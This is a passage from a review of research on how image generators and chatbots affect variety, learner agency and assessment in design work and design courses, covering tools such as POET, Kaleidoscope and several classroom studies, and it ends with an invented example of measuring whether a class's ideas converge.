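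Twenty-eight people, mostly recruited on college campuses, then used POET on four tasks. They rated its pictures as more different from one another than FLUX.1-dev's, by about 1.9 points on a 7-point scale for coffee machine advertisements and 3.0 for apartment interiors. They also rated their satisfaction with the results 0.6 points higher and seemed to need fewer rounds of prompting, though that last difference was unclear. Fewer rounds could mean that they found a good direction sooner or that they stopped looking earlier.

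Asking for variety directly didn't always work. One participant told the model not to use Superman as the only example of a superhero, and got heroes with even more of Superman's features. POET avoids this by describing alternatives instead of naming what to leave out.

Another version of POET learns from the pictures each user likes and dislikes. This could make users' results diverge, because their tastes differ, but it could also lead each person back to familiar things. Han and colleagues didn't compare the favourites that different participants chose, although several people worked on each task from the same starting prompt.

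### A map of common answers

In *Seeing the Hivemind*, Khan and Wester (2026) built a writing tool that shows users which answers are common. It sends the same request to a language model 12 times, maps the answers by similarity, and shades the crowded area yellow. A slider then moves new text away from the centre of that area. The software does this by comparing a large model with a smaller one and reducing the chance of words that are likely in both. It also penalises stock phrases, such as those that recur in the 12 answers.

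On creative writing prompts, the strong setting raised the average distance from the centre from 0.27 to 0.50. The distance between the new texts rose much less, from 0.40 to 0.49. If the texts had scattered evenly around the old centre, that distance would have been about 0.75, so they seem to have moved partly in the same direction. Khan and Wester take the increase in variety as evidence that the texts didn't simply gather somewhere new, but if many writers chose the strong setting, their work might still cluster in a different place.

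Sixteen people rated ready-made texts on a five-point scale. They rated texts from the strong setting as more useful than ordinary output (3.60 against 3.10) and more coherent (3.92 against 3.48). Those texts also scored higher on originality, but that difference could be due to chance. Because participants wrote nothing themselves, the study can't show whether the tool made different writers' work less alike.

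The map also confused people. Before hearing an explanation, only four of the 16 understood that yellow marked common answers, and six thought it marked the best ones. People who think yellow means best would steer towards the answers the tool is meant to help them avoid. Khan and Wester recommend labelling the yellow area "common". Designers could use a similar map for images, built from a dozen pictures generated from the same prompt, but it would also need clear labels.

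### Exploring a style

When asked for a picture in another artist's style, an image generator usually produces an imitation. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Style Replication to Style Exploration*, wanted to help artists develop their own style, so they first interviewed ten professional illustrators and concept artists. To change their style, these artists collect work they admire, analyse its composition, colour and linework, and ask why its maker made those choices. They then try parts of it in their own work and adjust in response to comments from clients, fans and other artists.

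Some of the ten used AI for ideas or source material, but none used it to explore style. They found generated pictures hard to learn from because the details didn't come from an artist's reasoning. One said of looking at AI results while working, "my ideas get locked in too easily", and used AI only when a client's request was already clear.

The researchers built a tool with three stages, called Analyze, Experiment and Resituate. The artist uploads one of their own works and one they admire. GPT-5 describes the admired work's techniques and likely intentions, and the artist chooses which elements to try. An image generator then produces four variations on the artist's own picture, each with an explanation of what changed. In the last stage, the software simulates comments from a professional artist, a fan and a social media audience.

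Sixteen professionals compared the three-stage tool with one that used the same image generator but only transferred the style of one picture to another. On seven-point scales, the three-stage tool scored 0.88 points higher for the artists' sense of control, 0.96 higher for reflection and 1.00 higher for creative self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to do creative work. Seven of the 16 had taken part in the interviews that shaped the tool, which may have made them more favourable to it. The researchers didn't measure the variety of the pictures, so the ratings aren't evidence that anyone tried more styles.

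Some artists benefited most from the written analysis. One said that once they understood the logic of a style, they could make the art themselves and didn't need the generated pictures. This suggests that AI could help artists without giving them a finished picture to copy. But when four artists used the tool for two weeks, they spent about 65% of their time on generating variations and only 26% on analysis.

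Each artist starts from their own work and chooses their own reference, which should help keep different artists' results distinct. The simulated comments could make results more alike if every artist gets similar advice from the same imaginary audience. Wang and colleagues tested neither possibility.

### Habits with ordinary tools

Designers don't need special software to change how they use an image generator. The car designers who advised Inkspire's developers often start with a single line or silhouette. Many of the professionals who tried FocusGen avoid generators when looking for ideas and browse sites such as Pinterest instead. Others ask a chatbot for ideas in words and then turn these into image prompts. The interviews don't show whether these habits widen designers' search.

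The evidence on **sketching before prompting** is indirect and mixed. In the poster experiments by Hou, Wang and colleagues, professionals who received AI only after sketching worked more slowly, without a clear gain in novelty. But Perttula and Liikkanen's participants covered more kinds of idea when they saw examples late. Sketching first may therefore preserve a person's own range of ideas without making the finished design look more novel. It might also keep designers' work different from one another's, since each would start from their own drawing, but neither study measured this.

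**Prompting away from the brief** means replacing its words with something more distant, such as asking for a still pond instead of a serene lamp. The participant in the avatar experiment who began with "Dragon" chose to work this way, so the case can't show that it would help others. Inkspire's analogies are the closest thing to a test, but the tool also had several other features, so the effect of the analogies alone is unclear. Designers who draw analogies from their own experience are probably less likely to choose the same ones than designers who all ask the same chatbot.

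**Asking for unfinished images** is still only advice. A designer can add "rough pencil outline" to any prompt, but the model may change only the drawing style and return a complete design in shaky lines, which leaves as much to copy as a polished picture would. Asking for only part of the object, such as the base of a lamp without its shade, would leave the rest for the designer to decide. None of these studies tested either request.

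## Courses that control when and how students use image generators

Teachers can require a whole class to sketch before prompting, while a designer has to stick to that plan alone. One course cut off the internet for a week, some classes used AI only as a step toward work students made by hand, and a series of architecture studios taught image generators from the start. None of the courses or experiments in this section measured whether students' work became more alike. Their results cover grades, confidence and students' own accounts of how they worked.

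### Revising a building design

In *Generative AI–Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) assigned students to tools at random, which none of the courses did. In spring 2024, 36 students at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, mostly in engineering, designed the overall shape of a research laboratory near their campus. After a one-hour introductory class with wooden blocks, each student had 30 minutes to sketch a design without outside pictures and 30 more to revise it.

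For the revision, half the students generated pictures with DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT. The other half browsed ArchDaily, a website of real architectural projects, for precedents (existing buildings that architects study before designing a new one). Four professors and four senior students then rated all 72 drawings for clarity, detail and visual communication. The students rated their own confidence after each phase. All scores in the table run from 1 to 5.

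| Average score | DALL-E 3: first design | DALL-E 3: revision | ArchDaily: first design | ArchDaily: revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' rating | 2.82 | 2.90 | 2.92 | 2.79 |
| Creativity of own design | 3.56 | 3.56 | 3.47 | 3.86 |
| General creative self-efficacy | 3.80 | 3.57 | 3.54 | 3.74 |

The judges' ratings rose slightly with DALL-E 3 and fell slightly with ArchDaily. The difference was 0.58 standard deviations in favour of DALL-E 3, but the plausible range runs from 0.48 in favour of ArchDaily to 1.64 in favour of DALL-E 3. The judges also agreed very little. The reliability of their average scores was 0.16 for the first drawings and 0.21 for the revisions, so only about a sixth to a fifth of the variation in those averages reflected shared judgments.

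DALL-E 3 may have helped the weaker students. Among students whose first drawings scored in the lower half, revisions made with DALL-E 3 scored higher than those made with ArchDaily. The tools made no clear difference in the upper half, and the contrast between the halves was only just significant (p = 0.046). Xiao and colleagues rightly call this result exploratory. They divided the students using the same unreliable ratings, so many may have been put in the wrong half. The "experienced" students were those in the upper half, who hadn't necessarily studied architecture.

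The clearest difference was in general creative self-efficacy, measured with statements such as "I have a good imagination". Relative to the ArchDaily group, the DALL-E 3 group's score fell by 0.54 standard deviations, with a range from 0.02 to 1.07. The DALL-E 3 group fell by 0.22 points and the ArchDaily group rose by 0.20, so almost half of the gap comes from students who became more confident after looking at real buildings, although Xiao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the drop in the DALL-E 3 group. The DALL-E 3 group also started higher, perhaps by chance, and scores that are high by chance tend to fall when measured again.

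Xiao and colleagues suggest several reasons for a loss of confidence. DALL-E 3 could produce images that didn't match a request, and one student complained, "This picture also has grass on the roof, you failed." Students may also have compared themselves with a very capable system, or lost track of which decisions were their own. The researchers didn't interview anyone afterwards, so they can't tell which reasons mattered.

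### Alternating phases with and without AI

Xiao and colleagues propose that teachers alternate between phases with and without AI, and ask students to separate their own contributions from the AI's. For example, a student might shape a building with wooden blocks, generate pictures of its façade, then put the pictures away and redraw the building. Comparing this drawing with the pictures would help the student see which decisions came from the pictures and what the student could do without AI.

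The experiment didn't test this proposal. Every student began without AI, and the DALL-E 3 group's confidence still fell, so an AI-free start didn't prevent the drop. A second AI-free phase might have restored their confidence, but no student had one. Researchers could test this by letting one group use AI throughout while another alternates between working with and without it, then measuring confidence after both groups have finished a drawing unaided.

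Alternation may also slow students down, as switching to AI after sketching did for the professionals in the poster experiments.

Xiao and colleagues also suggest that teachers give beginners AI for finding ideas and more experienced students AI for evaluating them. That advice depends on the unreliable division into two halves, so it needs a much better test before teachers use it to treat students differently.

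### A week without the internet

In a chapter of AMPS's *A Focus on Pedagogy*, a collection of papers from a 2025 conference, Saskia van Kampen describes a much stricter rule, which covered online resources in general and wasn't aimed at image generators. Van Kampen, who teaches graphic design at San Francisco State University, ran a three-week summer course on climate activism with a professor of environmental politics. The class spent the middle week at a remote field campus in the Sierra Nevada without internet access, though students could bring readings they had printed or downloaded.

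Each of the six students chose an object from the area, such as a pine cone, a piece of lichen or a stick damaged by bark beetles, and developed a campaign from it. In the mornings they hiked past burnt forest, abandoned mines and logging sites. In the afternoons they made rubbings, drew and worked out campaign ideas on paper. In group sessions, each student explained a subject and the others suggested audiences and outcomes.

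Van Kampen reports lively discussions, and one student said that working with many people "made me think more broadly" about the campaign's possible impact. But the course had no comparison group and produced no scores. The students also spent twelve hours a day together in unfamiliar surroundings, so their discussions might have been just as lively even with an internet connection.

Most students had only rough sketches by the final presentation, and the design students were disappointed not to have a finished portfolio piece. Van Kampen blames the short course for this, not the lack of internet. Students also had to pay for food and lodging during the field week, and they missed a week of paid work. Only one student registered the first year, and too few registered the second year for the course to run.

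Giving students different starting objects could help keep their work distinct, as varied starting plots may have done for Wan and Kalman's writers. A teacher could do this without banning the internet, though van Kampen didn't measure how it affected the similarity of students' work.

### AI suggestions and handmade objects

Teachers can also let students use AI but require them to make the result by hand. Okerlund, Vasquez and colleagues tried this in one 75-minute class at Wellesley College in autumn 2024 (*Fostering Co-creativity with Tangible Materials*). The 32 students were taking an introductory computing course, and most had little design training.

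The students first worked alone for five minutes, building at least three containers for carrying belongings across campus. Each table had only one material, such as Lego, Play-Doh, wooden planks or scraps of 3D-printed plastic. The students then spent five minutes building three more containers with teammates. Finally, the teams moved to a different material and designed cups for hot drinks with help from Gemini, Google's AI model. They could describe the material to Gemini or send a photograph of it.

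After each round, students drew a diagram of how they had worked and answered written questions. Of the 31 who judged Gemini's ideas, 19 said the ideas didn't suit their material. All five students with wooden planks said so, compared with two of the six with Play-Doh. Some suggestions required glue or stickers that the students didn't have. Even so, 16 of the 19 found the suggestions helpful in another way, such as making them think beyond the material in front of them.

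Building by hand gave students a quick way to check the AI's advice, since a cup that sounds plausible may not stand up when built from planks. This catches impossible ideas, but it doesn't make students look for different ones. Students showed a straight path from request to result in 13 of 22 diagrams. One student wrote that Gemini was the main contributor and that the team did what it suggested.

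Students also described Gemini's role differently in their diagrams and their writing. In the diagrams, 17 of 30 students showed it as a consultant and eight as an equal contributor, but in writing, 22 of 32 called it a co-contributor. Using only one of these records would misrepresent how much control the students felt they had. The AI round came last and used a new task and material, so it's impossible to tell from this class whether Gemini widened or narrowed the range of cups.

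Qu, Ling and Yang (2026), in *Integrating Flipped Learning and Generative AI for Practice-Based Design Education*, studied a full course at Hong Kong Polytechnic University in which 16 third-year students designed yarns and knitted samples from them. The students watched short videos about yarn and machinery before class, answered quiz questions and browsed work by earlier students. Flipped learning moves basic instruction out of class to leave more time for practice.

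Students could also generate pictures of knitted fabric with Seedream 4.5, a commercial image generator. They chose a colour, yarn, stitch, texture and style from menus, and the software turned their choices into a prompt they could edit. The course treated the pictures as early ideas to test on the machines, because the model could draw fabric that nobody could knit.

Qu and colleagues compared the students' marks with those of the previous year's class, which had the same teacher, project brief and marking criteria.

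| Average mark out of 100 | Previous year (12 students) | With videos and AI (16 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 79.5 | 84.4 |
| Design skills | 78.4 | 84.1 |
| Problem solving | 78.6 | 84.9 |
| Whole course | 80.0 | 84.9 |

The teacher also reported that many students finished two samples by week 8 or 9 instead of around week 11, and that some used the extra time to try a third.

The videos probably account for much of the improvement. Students rated the flipped lessons 4.17 out of 5 and the image generator 3.63. They gave the generator 4.06 for suggesting ideas they wouldn't have considered, but 3.00 for saving time and 2.94 for how much the final work drew on its pictures. In interviews, they said the videos had prepared them to use the machines. The two classes may also have differed in ability, and the teacher who marked both knew which class had the new lessons.

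The menus might lead a student to an unfamiliar yarn, but they give the whole class the same choices. Three sample prompts from the course all specify a close-up of wool yarn in a "cozy style". Qu and colleagues could check for convergence by having judges sort photographs of both years' samples without knowing which year each came from. They could also compare each year's average embedding distance, which would account for the different class sizes.

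### An AI limited to hints and questions

In *Workmanship of Learning*, Huang, Huang and Wensveen (2026) kept AI available but restricted its answers. They designed their tool within a bachelor's course at Eindhoven University of Technology. It teaches designers to create patterns by programming in p5.js, a code library for visual work, and is not an image generator.

An early version of the tool let learners use GPT-5 without restrictions, and they often copied its code with little thought. Huang and colleagues then rewrote the chat's instructions so that it would give short explanations and ask questions instead of supplying a full solution. Learners begin with a simple pattern and change its code. They can highlight any part of the code to get an explanation, and save annotated snapshots as they go.

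Five people tried the tool in one-hour sessions, with 30 minutes to make a pattern for a farmers' market. They were a master's student, a recent graduate, two design researchers and a professional graphic designer. Three had never done creative coding, and the other two had done very little.

Interviews suggested the restriction only partly worked. Some participants still found the chat's answers "magical" and too complete. The explanations of highlighted code were more useful for learning, because they made the code's rules clearer without solving the task. Participants also wanted to take over from the AI gradually as they learned. But Huang and colleagues didn't test what participants learned or compare the restricted chat with an unrestricted one, so it's unclear how much the restriction reduced copying.

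The same rule would be harder to apply to pictures. A chatbot can explain one line of code and leave the rest to the learner, but an image generator asked for a poster usually returns a whole poster. A teacher could instead start with a chatbot that asks questions about the student's own sketch, such as what a viewer should notice first, and allow image generation later.

### Guidance, self-experimentation and prompt recipes

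Teachers who allow image generators also have to decide how much prompting to teach. Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, interviewed eight artists and hobbyists, surveyed 159 and then observed 17 using an image generator. They conclude that many people preferred to experiment on their own even when guidance helped, because they feared that guidance would limit their creativity.

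The survey results support guidance more than that conclusion suggests. 52.8% of respondents preferred tutorials from third parties such as YouTubers, while 29.6% preferred self-experimentation. The most common reason for avoiding tutorials was confusing terminology (37.0%), ahead of a preference for experimenting (29.6%).

The 17 people in the last study completed two tasks with a comic-style guide to how image generators work and two by experimenting without it. Sixteen said the guide helped them understand how text prompts produce pictures. Average satisfaction was 3.91 out of 5 with the guide and 3.36 without it. Only four people resisted the guide because they wanted to protect their creative freedom, and one of them said he would recommend it to newcomers.

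These tasks provide little evidence about whether guidance narrows a search. In the text-to-image tasks, participants tried to match a picture they had been given, so their satisfaction partly reflected how close they came. The four who resisted were worried about open-ended creative work, which needs a different test.

Experimenting alone also left people with mistaken beliefs. Ten of the 17 participants said beforehand that they understood how image generators work. Yet five participants thought the software searches the web and combines what it finds, and another five thought it retrieves pictures from an existing collection. Several blamed their own prompts for every bad result. Someone who doesn't know that results vary by chance may keep rewording a good prompt when they only needed to run it again.

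Prompt recipes are ready-made wordings and settings that students copy. They can help a beginner get a usable picture quickly. But when a whole class copies one recipe, everyone starts with the same style words, which could make their pictures more alike. Recipes also come without an explanation of why they work. One survey respondent, told to copy a set of settings, asked, "What does that even mean?"

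Teachers could instead have students test the parts of a recipe. Students might run the same prompt with and without "cinematic lighting", or with guidance weights of 3 and 7.5, and compare several results from each. They would learn what the words and settings do while still deciding what to try. This approach would fit Liu and colleagues' recommendation that guidance be optional and available while people work, but nobody has compared it with teaching recipes.

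The architecture experiment provides a little evidence for teaching students to revise. Xiao and colleagues found that students who more often built on earlier pictures, or criticised specific faults in them, reported larger drops in workload. The total number of prompts made no clear difference. But this analysis covered only 16 students, and the results were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

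### Restriction or early fluency

In *Development and applications of Generative AI in architectural design studios*, Gül, Delikanlı and colleagues (2025) support introducing the tools early. They taught image generators in architecture studios at Istanbul Technical University over three semesters. By the third, students were learning Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and ComfyUI, a program in which users connect the steps of image generation themselves. They also tried the researchers' own tool, which turned a collage into a single picture.

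Near the end of that semester, 96% of 24 students said AI had helped their creativity. This was their own judgment, and the study didn't compare them with students in a studio that taught no AI. Gül and colleagues also observed that students who knew the tools better made more progress, and that some gave up when they couldn't get the tools to generate missing parts of a design.

In interviews, six students said that after the workshops they used AI mostly while a design was still uncertain, and less or not at all once it had settled. Some felt generated material wasn't fully theirs, so they altered or remade it. Students can therefore learn to limit their use of AI without a formal rule, though six interviews are too few to show how common this is.

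Gül and colleagues noticed that generated images tended to share a style even when students were skilled with the tools, though they didn't measure the similarity. General architectural terms often gave poor results, so students had to specify a style, often by naming a graphic artist or a well-known building. One prompt for an overgrown Greek temple included "trending on ArtStation" and "hyper detailed", which resemble the stock phrases in the Discord prompts from 2022.

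Students are likely to use image generators at work, which is a reason to teach them early. The argument is strongest for knowledge that will stay useful when the software changes. For example, a designer who understands guidance can lower it when the results look too similar. Tricks for one product go out of date sooner, and the Istanbul collage tool used Midjourney 5.2, which is already dated.

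The case for restricting image generators is strongest when students are first looking for ideas. Warnings didn't stop Jansson and Smith's participants from copying examples, so hiding the examples at first may work better. Perttula and Liikkanen's results also support showing examples later. Okerlund and colleagues add that professionals can use AI deliberately because they have an established way of working, which beginners are still developing. But in the poster experiments, AI raised novelty most at the idea stage, so students who can't use it then may also miss some striking ideas.

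Banning image generators for a whole degree would be hard to justify on this evidence. Students would then have to learn the tools at work, under deadlines and without a teacher to question the results. Unrestricted use from the first day is also risky, because students may never find out what they would have drawn without the tools.

A short AI-free start to each project is a reasonable compromise. It takes little time and gives students some ideas of their own to compare with the generated ones. The rest of the project could follow the cycle of own ideas, search, generation and checking that Xia and colleagues proposed. Teachers with two parallel groups could test the approach by giving only one group the AI-free start, then comparing the range of each student's ideas and how similar the finished work is within each group.

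## Critique, process records and assessment

Even with a rule about when students may use an image generator, a teacher still has to find out which decisions the students made themselves. Teachers usually learn this in a critique, a studio discussion of work in progress among the teacher, the maker and other students. *Critsly and StudioCrit* (2026), which presents software for studio courses, describes critique as connecting the changing work with the learner's intentions and other people's judgment. For example, a student pins up a sketch of a library and explains that the door faces the park because families will come from there. A classmate points out that most visitors arrive by bus on the other side. The student can then move the door or find a better reason for keeping it there.

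This only works if the student has a reason to give. Critique therefore also tests learner agency, a student's real control over the aims, choices and reasons behind the work.

### Polished pictures in a critique

A pencil sketch shows which parts of a design are still undecided. A generated picture of a student's library design can include brick arches, evening light and a crowd on the steps, even if the student chose none of them. If someone asks about the arches during a critique, the student may have no answer. The group can still discuss the light, so the conversation shifts to how the picture looks and leaves out parts of the design such as the door.

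Common Edge's *When the Image Looks Smarter Than the Designer*, an opinion essay, warns of architecture students who come to a review with "more images than understanding". Teachers report similar problems. In *Rethinking Design Education in an AI-Enabled Era*, Tekmen Araci, Ranscombe and colleagues (2026) reflect on their teaching in Australia and New Zealand. One of the four observed that when persuasive images appear early, students may choose ideas for their looks rather than the strength of the concept. In Harvard Design Magazine, Humbi Song describes students who arrive with a promising spatial idea. Forty minutes later they are refining a Midjourney picture and have often forgotten the best parts of that idea. None of these writers counted how often this happens.

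Generated pictures can also help a discussion if people treat them as provisional. In the workshops described in *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (2026), facilitators asked participants to critique the pictures. One participant noticed that the model had added semi-transparent displays and developed a new reason for the design from them. Others rejected the future a picture showed.

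### Comments on unmade ceramics

Ceramics teachers often have to judge a pot from a beginner's drawing of it. In *AI-assisted design communication in ceramic-crafts education*, Kang, Lee and Hong (2025) tested whether generated pictures make this easier. Twelve first-year students spent a week on each of three methods: drawing by hand, typing prompts, and combining a sketch with a prompt. With each method, they designed a practical kettle, an artistic kettle and a piece of their choice. The tool used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model that the researchers had tuned on 52,100 photographs of Korean ceramics. Two professors then wrote comments on every design.

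| Average number of comments | Hand drawing | Prompt | Sketch and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 36.7 | 38.0 | 37.5 |
| Detailed comments | 19.1 | 31.7 | 29.0 |
| Comments on technique | 2.9 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Comments on creativity | 6.8 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Detailed comments on creativity | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

The paper describes these as averages per design, but the figures fit averages per student, across all three designs.

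The professors wrote about as much for each method, but their comments on generated pictures were more specific. For example, one professor advised widening the base of a pot to lower its centre of mass. Comments on creativity fell, but the drop was entirely in vague remarks such as "creative". Detailed comments on creativity rose slightly.

It's less clear whose ideas the professors were discussing. Students said the professors had understood their intentions in 91.6% of the designs made from prompts, the highest share of the three methods. Yet the students found prompts the hardest way to express their intentions, and they felt less ownership of the results (2.67, compared with 4.08 for designs made from a sketch and a prompt). Some may have adopted the model's design as their own intention after seeing it. One student said chance results were sometimes better than the design she had wanted.

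Combining a sketch with a prompt looks like the better compromise, because students felt as much ownership as with hand drawing and still received detailed comments. But some used pictures from the web instead of their own sketches, and professors disagreed about whether this was plagiarism.

One generated cup combined materials that no known ceramic technique can join, and professors wanted an instructor present when beginners use the tool. The professors could also see which designs were generated. The students didn't make the pots as part of the experiment, so it can't show whether more detailed comments led to better pots. Kang and colleagues also didn't measure whether different students' designs became more alike.

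### Five years of collages in Johannesburg

Students' work can also become more alike without an image generator. *Restoring student agency in post-digital visualisation* (Deminey and van der Wath, 2025) describes a second-year interior design project at the University of Johannesburg. Each student made a digital collage of an imagined space that expressed who they were as a designer. The teachers wanted students to stop treating software skill and photorealistic pictures as the goal. They used action research, changing the project each year in response to what they had seen the year before.

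| Year | Main changes | What the teachers saw |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Students use any software, at home during lockdown | Many unsure how to begin; some collages disjointed |
| 2021 | Questionnaire about oneself, word cloud, written explanation | More personal work, some with several layers of meaning |
| 2022 | Model examples, peer review of drafts, set software, new assistant | Better technique, more similar symbols |
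| 2023 | No examples or peer review; questionnaire done alone over a break | Good technique, few layered stories |
| 2024 | ChatGPT helps sort questionnaire answers; later peer review, then another draft | More varied work, as an early impression |

Deminey and van der Wath suspect that peer review in 2022 led students to play down unusual features of their work. But variety didn't recover when they dropped peer review in 2023, so it probably wasn't the only cause. The model examples could have caused fixation in 2022, and the new assistant stressed technique. In 2023, students had no help with the questionnaire meant to supply their personal material.

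The project can't show which change mattered, because several things changed each year and each class was different. The teachers also judged variety by eye, knowing which year they were looking at. Students' views come from a focus group with eight of the 35 students in the second cycle. They valued the chance to reflect on themselves, and one said it was a reminder not to do "what everyone else is doing".

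The 2024 version gave students time for another draft after the peer review, so teachers could point out any new conformity before the final submission. Other courses could do the same. Students also handed in their ChatGPT prompts and the responses. These records would let teachers check whether ChatGPT had summed up many students' answers with the same few themes, which could have made their collages more alike.

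### Kaleidoscope's record of the design process

In *Kaleidoscope*, Sterman, Nicholas and colleagues (2023) describe an online space they built where student teams could keep a much fuller record. They introduced it in autumn 2020, before image generators were widely available, in a fully remote user interface design course at the University of California, Berkeley. Teams could post sketches, notes, code and links, and comment on each item. By the end of the semester, 149 users had posted 3,268 items and left 1,077 pieces of feedback.

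The record helped most when students looked back on their work. Some used it to see how their ideas had developed, and teams drew on it for their final portfolios. One student compared it to "version control for prototyping", referring to software that stores every earlier version of a program.

Students had to interrupt their work to save it, and they often couldn't tell which sketches would matter later. Many wanted to show only polished work, even to teammates. One student didn't document bad ideas because they were bad, and didn't document good ones because they would stay around anyway. Records made this way leave out the abandoned ideas that would show how widely a student explored.

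The course also required students to submit some assignments through Kaleidoscope. Some teams came to see it as a submission platform and uploaded work only when something was due. Early software faults made this habit worse, and it continued after the researchers fixed the faults. Teaching assistants posted praise in Kaleidoscope but put critical feedback in a separate, private system, so classmates couldn't learn from it.

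Sterman and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't test whether keeping records improved anyone's designs, so their study is better evidence of how students use a record than of what they learn from it. Kaleidoscope also lacked special features for live critique.

### What student teams wrote about AI

A reflection written at the end of a project takes less work than a continuous record. Huang and Poon (2026), in *SuperSkillsStack*, analysed reflections from 80 student teams who had studied places such as clinics, parks and food centres. The teams could use chatbots and image generators, but didn't have to. Huang and Poon looked for four abilities:

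- **Agency:** deciding how and when to use AI.
- **Domain knowledge:** checking its output against what the team knew about the place.
- **Imagination:** using it to help generate ideas.
- **Taste:** judging and refining what it produced.

Teams said they used AI mostly to get started. One team didn't use it for the site analysis because it couldn't reflect the site's physical conditions. Another found that generated images didn't match the site's layout. A third judged AI suggestions with a checklist covering feasibility, the interviews and the brief.

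Taste appeared in every team's reflection, but the questions made this likely. Teams were asked where AI had not worked well and what they had done about it, so almost any answer would describe judging and correcting AI output. Huang and Poon conclude that students showed strong agency. The reflections do show that teams could describe good judgment, but nobody checked the accounts against prompts, drafts or the finished designs, and there was no comparison group working without AI.

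Other students described giving up some control. In *Tracing the Invisible*, Naik, Shukla and colleagues (2025) studied reflections from 33 teams designing a fitness tracker in a course at a large Midwestern university. One team called AI a "third-party" for settling group decisions. That can end an argument quickly, but the team may then have no reason of its own to give in a critique. The students wrote their reflections only near the end of the project, when they may have forgotten earlier choices or made them sound neater than they were.

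### Logs, rejected options and grades

**Prompt and image logs** can show where an idea came from after its maker has forgotten. Bloomer's *From Automation to Augmentation* describes a course at Central Connecticut State University in which students saved their prompts and screenshots, with short notes on why they kept, changed or rejected each result. One student first asked broadly for a modern sustainability poster and got predictable environmental symbols. After critique and research, the student specified the audience, message and type, and noticed how readily the model returned to clichés. Bloomer gives no figures for the class, so this case doesn't show how often logs help.

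Logs become a formality when students assemble them the night before the deadline or when nobody reads them. In the fitness tracker course, teachers asked teams to cite and explain their use of AI, and promised that using it wouldn't lower their grades. *Rethinking Citation of AI Sources in Student-AI Collaboration within HCI Design Education* (Shukla, Naik and colleagues, 2025) analysed 70 mentions of AI in the teams' work. Only 12 were full citations. Another 36 named AI without a version or date, and 22 appeared only in reflections or appendices. Sterman and colleagues suggest letting design software save the history automatically, so students would only need to explain the important changes. A teacher could then pick one entry and ask about it in the critique.

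**Showing rejected alternatives** is meant to stop students from settling on the first convincing picture. Bloomer's students brought failed results to critiques, and Tekmen Araci and colleagues describe classes in which students compared several results and justified their choice. A student can get around this by choosing a favourite first and then generating two weak alternatives with one click. The teacher can make that harder by discussing the alternatives before the student has developed any of them.

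**Marking which decisions were the student's** prevents a model's details from being mistaken for design choices. Shukla and colleagues propose AI contribution statements for this purpose. "AI was used for inspiration" is too vague to be useful, but people can discuss a specific statement such as "I placed the door. The model added the arches, and I kept them because they shade the steps." Students can still invent the reason afterwards, so it helps to compare the statement with an early sketch.

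Naming the decisions a student made describes their contribution better than a percentage does. NC State University's *Design Authorship in the AI Age* reports on workshops in which Byungsoo Kim had students turn their own sketches into pictures at rising levels of AI influence. In preliminary results, students tended to stop feeling that a design was theirs when the software's AI influence setting was above about 50%. But that setting doesn't measure how many decisions the student made, and even at 30% the software might have changed the feature that mattered most.

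**Grading the range explored** is meant to stop students from earning full marks with one attractive picture. Bloomer's rubrics already reward revision and reasoning alongside the finished work. A teacher could also give marks for the number of different kinds of idea, which is what the variety measure counts. Students might then pad their work with directions they never considered seriously. Counting kinds of idea instead of pictures, and giving no extra marks after the third or fourth kind, would reduce the incentive to pad.

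### A check on the whole class

Grading each student for range, even carefully, would miss a loss of variety across the class, like the one in Ana, Ben and Chloe's posters. Another invented example shows how a teacher could detect it.

Twenty students each post three directions for a neighbourhood library poster before using an image generator. They then use one for a week and post three directions again. Each direction is a small pencil sketch with a one-line caption, so that polish doesn't reveal which round it came from. Two colleagues who don't teach the class receive all 120 sketches in random order, without names or dates, and separately sort them by main idea. The teacher then counts how many different main ideas appear in each round.

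| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average kinds per student | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Kinds across the class | 24 | 15 |
| Average students per kind | 2 | 4 |

Before using the tool, 12 students had two kinds of idea each and eight had three. The class had 24 different kinds in total, each shared by two students on average. Afterwards, all 20 students had three kinds each, but the class had only 15 different kinds, each shared by four students on average. A teacher grading students individually would see 12 improve and none get worse, even though the class had lost more than a third of its kinds of idea.

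Experienced colleagues are better sorters than classmates because, as Gül et al. point out, work that seems inventive to students may look unremarkable to a professor who has seen many more examples. If one sorter finds a fall from 24 kinds to 15 and the other, who divides ideas more finely, finds a fall from 31 to 20, they still agree that variety fell. Pencil sketches hide differences in colour and finish, so the teacher would need to compare the original pictures separately to detect a shared style.

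The fall alone doesn't show that the image generator caused it. Students might have run out of ideas by the second round, copied posts from the first, or responded to the same advice in a critique. The Johannesburg collages became more alike without any AI-generated pictures.

To rule out these causes, the teacher needs a second group of 20 who do both rounds on the same brief, with the same time and teaching, but without an image generator. If this group goes from 24 kinds to 22, it loses two kinds while the group with the tool lost nine, so the tool may account for about seven. If it also falls to 15, the tool probably isn't the cause.

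If there are two parallel classes, the teacher should assign the tool to individual students by lot rather than to one whole class, since classes differ. Students should not see each other's directions until both rounds are over. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the teacher can randomly reassign the 40 students to two groups on paper many times and count how often a gap of seven or more appears. A third group using image search would help show whether the effect comes from generated pictures or from looking at pictures in general.

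A teacher with only one class can split it into two groups of ten and compare the groups. Neither group's total is comparable to the 24 kinds from the full class, because 30 sketches will usually contain fewer kinds than 60.

The result shouldn't affect anyone's grade, because students can't control how many others have the same idea, but it can be useful in a critique. The teacher can pin up the sketches in groups by kind and ask the students in the largest group to compare their logs. If six of them typed "cosy library at night", they can see where the shared idea probably came from, and each can try a direction that nobody else has posted.
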